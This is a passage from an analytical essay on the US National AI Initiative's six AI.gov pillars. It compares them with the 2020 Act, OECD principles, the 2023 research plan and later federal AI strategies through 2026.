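The 2021 slide describes this pillar as working with "like-minded allies" toward a global environment for AI that supports democratic values. The text on AI.gov, as HealthITAnalytics quoted it, adapts a passage from *AI with American Values*, a page on the earlier White House site. In the old passage, the AI "we develop" must reflect "fundamental American values". The new one changes this to AI that the nation "develops and uses" and to "these fundamental values". Dropping "American" makes the values easier to share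 with allies, and adding "uses" extends the commitment beyond development.

The agreements behind the pillar also predate it. An earlier list on the White House site has eight international documents, dated from September 2017 to September 2020. The most important is the set of AI principles that the OECD adopted in May 2019. The United States was one of 42 countries to approve them, according to *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019), an announcement from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

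The OECD has five principles for trustworthy AI: it should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. The G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles based on these in June 2019. Neither set is legally binding.

The Global Partnership on AI is a forum for joint projects by governments and outside experts. According to Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, the G7 countries agreed to establish it in 2018, and its projects explore regulatory issues and opportunities for developing AI. In 2024 its members merged its work with the OECD's.

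The *Declaration of the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (25 September 2020) is narrower and concerns cooperation in AI research and development. The two governments mention shared practice on public datasets, as well as democratic values and national security. The declaration could also go under innovation, but it fits better here because it is an agreement between governments.

The text quoted from AI.gov covered only part of what such cooperation could include. *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer et al., 2021), a report from the Brookings Institution think tank, listed trade and investment, consistent regulation, and the use of AI for global problems as reasons to cooperate, alongside research and democratic principles.

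The United States still signs broad, non-binding texts. In February 2026 it joined more than 80 countries in the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, which has seven "pillars of action", including "secure and trusted AI". MeriTalk reported that China, Iran and Russia also signed, so the signatories extended well beyond the "like-minded allies" of 2021.

### A government system that decides about people

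If an agency lets the benefits system described above decide which claims to pay, the system belongs under applications, because a government body runs it to deliver a service. But testing it for bias, explaining its decisions to claimants and monitoring it regularly belong under trustworthy AI. Parker's phrase "leveraging trustworthy AI for government" and the 2020 order promoting "the use of trustworthy artificial intelligence" both combine the two pillars.

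Government systems and rules that bind only agencies could reasonably go under applications. Guidance that private companies could also follow, such as NIST's framework, would go under trustworthy AI. The 2020 order would then count as applications, which matches the earlier AI.gov, which listed the order under "AI in Government".

The placement matters because wider use and protection can conflict. In the order, Trump presented trust partly as a condition for adoption. But EPIC, in its response to the 2021 site, noted that it had urged the White House and Congress to put human rights before AI adoption. It recommended two baselines for regulating AI, the OECD principles and the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, a 2018 text from civil society groups that includes a right to a final decision by a person.

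The two approaches could lead to different results for the benefits system. Under the order, the agency could use the system if the advantages significantly outweighed the risks, the agency could assess and manage those risks, and it met the other principles. A claimant could insist on a human decision under the Universal Guidelines, even if the system made fewer mistakes than the staff.

The argument for the order's approach is that rejecting a more accurate system also hurts claimants, who then wait longer and face more human error. Supporters of EPIC's approach can respond that the people harmed by a system's mistakes are often not the ones who benefit from its savings, so the total benefits can outweigh the total harms even when a few people are seriously harmed.

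Claimants can't challenge a system that they don't know about. EPIC had already successfully sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, to enforce its duties on public records and open meetings. The inventories should reveal a benefits system, but the order lets an agency decide for itself which systems are exempt as national security systems. That exemption could keep a tool for screening visa applicants out of public view.

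## How the pillars compare with the law, the research plan and later federal strategies

Congress did not write the six pillars, and they had no legal force. Agencies' obligations came from the Act, presidential orders and the budget, so a pillar mattered only to the extent that its subject also appeared in one of those.

### The eight activities in the Act

The Act requires the President to carry out activities that "include" eight items listed in the U.S. Code. Because the list is open-ended, work under a pillar that matches none of the eight could still belong to the Initiative. Congress wrote the list before the pillars existed, so the matches below are inferred from subject matter.

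| Activity in the Act | Nearest pillar |
|---|---|
| 1. Steady support for AI research through grants, testbeds, data and computing | Innovation; Infrastructure |
| 2. School, college, vocational and informal education | Education and Training |
| 3. Research and training that connect computing with fields such as law, health and ethics | Education and Training; Innovation |
| 4. Planning and coordination among agencies, including on standards | None, though the standards work fits Advancing Trustworthy AI |
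| 5. Outreach to citizen groups, industry, and civil rights and disability rights organizations | None |
| 6. Use of existing federal investments to advance the Initiative | None |
| 7. A network of AI research institutes | Innovation |
| 8. Cooperation with strategic allies on trustworthy AI | International Cooperation |

The three activities without a pillar are ways of running the Initiative, which may be why they didn't become website headings. Public outreach is the most significant omission, because Congress wanted the Initiative to take public input into account. The Initiative Office still did some public outreach. In 2022, it used AI.gov to publish more than 60 responses to a request for comments on the federal research plan.

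The "Applications" pillar has the weakest basis in the Act's list of eight activities, none of which is about the government's own use of AI. It has more support elsewhere in the Act. One of the Initiative's purposes covers the use of trustworthy AI in the public sector, and the office must promote agencies' access to the Initiative's results. The same chapter of the U.S. Code also has sections on an AI center at NOAA and a veterans' health initiative.

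Parker's version of this pillar included national security, but the Act gives the Initiative no authority to direct or interfere with intelligence activities, or to change what is classified.

Trustworthy AI is also more prominent in the Act's purposes than in its activities. No activity is devoted to it, and it appears only in the one on allies and, indirectly, in the one on standards.

### Who held the working powers

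Congress gave planning and budgeting to the Interagency Committee. The director of OSTP co-chairs it with an official from the Commerce Department, NSF or the Energy Department, in annual rotation. Besides coordinating the agencies' research and education programs, the committee has three main tasks:

- **Strategic plan:** it had to write a plan with "goals, priorities, and metrics" within two years of 1 January 2021, and must update it at least every three years.
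- **Joint budget:** each year it proposes a coordinated budget for the Initiative to OMB, with enough in each area to meet the plan's goals.
- **Annual report:** it reports to committees of the House and Senate within 90 days of the President's budget request.

The committee can propose a budget, but Congress decides what to spend. The Act lists seven subjects for the plan: research priorities, long-term funding, ethics and safety, datasets, computing, education and the research institutes. The list omits international cooperation and the government's own use of AI.

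The Initiative Office has only a supporting role and depends on other agencies for resources. The Act lets agencies lend it staff and requires OSTP to send Congress an annual estimate of the office's costs, with a summary of what each agency will contribute.

### Strategy or website headings

The best evidence that the pillars were a strategy is Parker's statement that they define one for the nation. Her list also followed the Year One report, which described policies agencies were already carrying out. A strategy can set a direction without deadlines or targets.

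But the Act sets out what a strategic plan for AI should contain, and the pillars lack most of it. They are unranked priorities with no metrics or verifiable goals. In its launch announcement, the White House (2021) described AI.gov as a website for "connecting the American people with information" and did not mention the pillars. Like the four themes on the White House's earlier AI.gov, the six pillars did not last.

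The second view fits the evidence better. The pillars were a way to present a strategy whose operative parts were in other documents. They still showed what officials wanted to emphasize, and giving trustworthy AI its own heading was a deliberate choice. But the pillars could not have helped anyone choose between two programs competing for the same money.

### The nine research strategies of 2023

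The plan that the Act required is the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). The Select Committee on AI, acting as the Interagency Committee, published it in May 2023, four months after the deadline. It has nine strategies:

1. Make long-term investments in fundamental and responsible AI research.
2. Develop effective ways for people and AI to work together.
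3. Understand and address AI's ethical, legal and social implications.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI.
6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand the workforce that AI research needs.
8. Expand partnerships between government and others, including companies and universities.
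9. Establish a coordinated approach to international collaboration in AI research.

The first eight strategies came from earlier plans, and the ninth was new. Many of their subjects overlap with the pillars, but the nine strategies are about research. For example, an agency might write rules for using a benefits system under the trustworthy AI pillar, and fund research on how to detect bias in such systems under the third strategy. The council explicitly left regulation and governance to other documents, including NIST's risk framework. None of the nine strategies covers the government's adoption of AI, so "Applications" has no counterpart here either.

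The National Science and Technology Council's plan defines trustworthy AI more fully than Parker's message. It includes all nine principles from the 2020 order on government use, four of which Parker had left out, and adds "advancing equity".

As the Act required, the council also proposed metrics, including spending on AI research and education and the numbers of fellowships, multi-agency programs and NAIRR users. These measure activity more than results, so an agency could increase all of them without making any AI system safer. None is specific to international work.

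Because the Act requires an update at least every three years, the next plan was due by May 2026. The AI Action Plan recommended one, and NSF had already asked for public comments in April 2025. CSET reported that the new plan was to formally prioritize theoretical, computational and experimental research. In its January 2026 briefing, the House Science Committee mentioned the request for comments but no finished plan.

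### When AI.gov dropped the six

The White House probably removed the six pillars from AI.gov on 30 October 2023, when it relaunched the site. They were still there on 18 March 2023, when Brodie copied the description of the Initiative. No available account of the relaunch mentions their removal, so the exact date is uncertain.

The new version of the site accompanied President Biden's executive order on AI and focused on hiring. Axios (2023) had reported that it would let people submit one résumé for all AI-related jobs in government. VentureBeat also described it as a guide to safety standards, civil rights and the labor market. VentureBeat wrote that the site had information on the National AI Initiative, so older material may have survived on inner pages, but the article wrongly credited Biden's order with creating the Initiative. By January 2024, Fortune (2024) found the site "primarily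 dedicated to recruiting". *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, by the government's AI and Tech Talent Task Force, calls the site's application page a "single front door" for applicants.

Biden's order had eight "guiding principles and priorities" instead of six pillars: safety and security, innovation and competition, workers, equity and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and global leadership. Innovation, government use and international work remained separate subjects. The order spread most of what AI.gov had called trustworthy AI across several principles and gave research infrastructure no principle of its own.

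Unlike the pillars, the order was binding on agencies and set more than 100 requirements. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. AI.gov then became the home of his administration's *AI Action Plan*. In June 2026, the site showed the plan with its three pillars and a list of Trump's executive orders, including the 2019 and 2020 orders behind much of the earlier arrangement. It no longer showed the six pillar headings.

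### The three pillars of the AI Action Plan

On AI.gov, the White House divides the Action Plan's 30 topics among three pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" has 15, "Build American AI Infrastructure" has eight, and "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" has seven. The table shows where the subjects of the six earlier pillars went.

| Pillar in 2021 | Place in the AI Action Plan |
|---|---|
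| Innovation | Keeps a heading, which now also covers deregulation, manufacturing and adoption |
| Infrastructure | Keeps a heading, now for energy, chips and data centers |
| International Cooperation | Keeps a heading, now for diplomacy, exports and security |
| Advancing Trustworthy AI | No heading; research on understanding and testing AI is under innovation, secure design is under infrastructure, and testing for national security risks is under diplomacy and security |
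| Education and Training | No heading; AI skills are under innovation, and training to build and run data centers is under infrastructure |
| Applications | No heading; government and military adoption are under innovation |

The meaning of "infrastructure" changed the most. In 2021 it meant computers, data and testbeds for researchers. The Action Plan's version begins with electricity, because the White House argues that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has expanded its grid. It includes faster permits, a larger grid, domestic chip factories and high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. On the day the White House released the plan, Trump signed an order to support large data center projects, including those that need more than 100 megawatts.

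The 2025 scheme still includes research infrastructure, but the House Science Committee lists NAIRR and better access to scientific datasets under the innovation pillar. Spending on "infrastructure" is therefore not comparable between the two schemes, since a shared research computer would count only in 2021 and a power line only in 2025.

The innovation and international pillars bring back ideas that lost their own headings in 2021. The first innovation topic, "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation," resembles the removal of barriers in the 2019 order. The international pillar revives the protection of American technology, with topics on export controls and countering Chinese influence. It still includes work with allies, but mainly aims to get them to adopt American AI, chips and standards. The return to earlier themes is unsurprising because Michael Kratsios, who helped lead the first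 Trump administration's AI policy, was the OSTP director when his office led the new plan.

The Action Plan is closer to a working strategy than the six pillars were. Trump ordered it in January 2025, and the administration received more than 10,000 public comments. Many of the plan's actions name the agencies that should carry them out, but they are still recommendations. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. The Action Plan was not among these sources. However, Trump signed three of the six orders on the day the plan was released, and they made parts of it binding within the government.

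### The Initiative in December 2026

The Initiative and its office still exist in law, but it is unclear whether the office has a director or any staff. In September 2025, GAO named the office as one of ten groups with a role in overseeing or advising on federal AI. This is weak evidence that anyone worked there, because GAO relied largely on laws, charters and websites, and OSTP officials sent written comments but declined to meet its auditors. UIDP, a network that connects universities and companies, told its members in 2025 to watch for announcements from the office.

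Parker, whom Physics World calls the office's "inaugural director", left the government in 2022 and was later among Trump's choices for science posts in his second term. In late 2026, GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* listed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the White House lead on AI. Clayton also heads a new "Super Intelligence Force", which is separate from the Initiative Office.

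The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence". The order applies to websites, reports and other documents that are not laws, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order uses the Act's definition of AI for the new term, so the term covers the same technology. Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that the Act and the office keep their names and that existing legal definitions are unchanged.

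Congress appears not to have renewed the Act. In January 2026, the House Science Committee said its hearing on the Action Plan would inform future legislation to renew the Act. At that hearing, the Republican Jay Obernolte discussed two narrower measures. His CREATE AI Act would establish NAIRR in law, and a planned bill would do the same for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved ten separate bills on AI and data centers, none of which was described as a renewal of the Initiative. Each drew at most one opposing vote, and the committee approved the CREATE AI Act 29 to 0. Other bills covered AI in schools, the reporting of flaws in AI systems, and the measurement of data centers' energy and water use.

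Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act comes closest, because it would change the 2020 Act itself. According to the official title in wtfvote.us' *To amend the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2026), the bill would establish a center for AI research, development and evaluation. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee supported the bill unanimously but postponed possible changes to the center's funding. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have raised the authorized amount to $100 million.

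Without a renewal, the Initiative ends on 1 January 2031, ten years after the Act took effect. The clause that sets this end date mentions only the Initiative, not the office. But all the office's duties relate to the Initiative, so the office would have little left to do.
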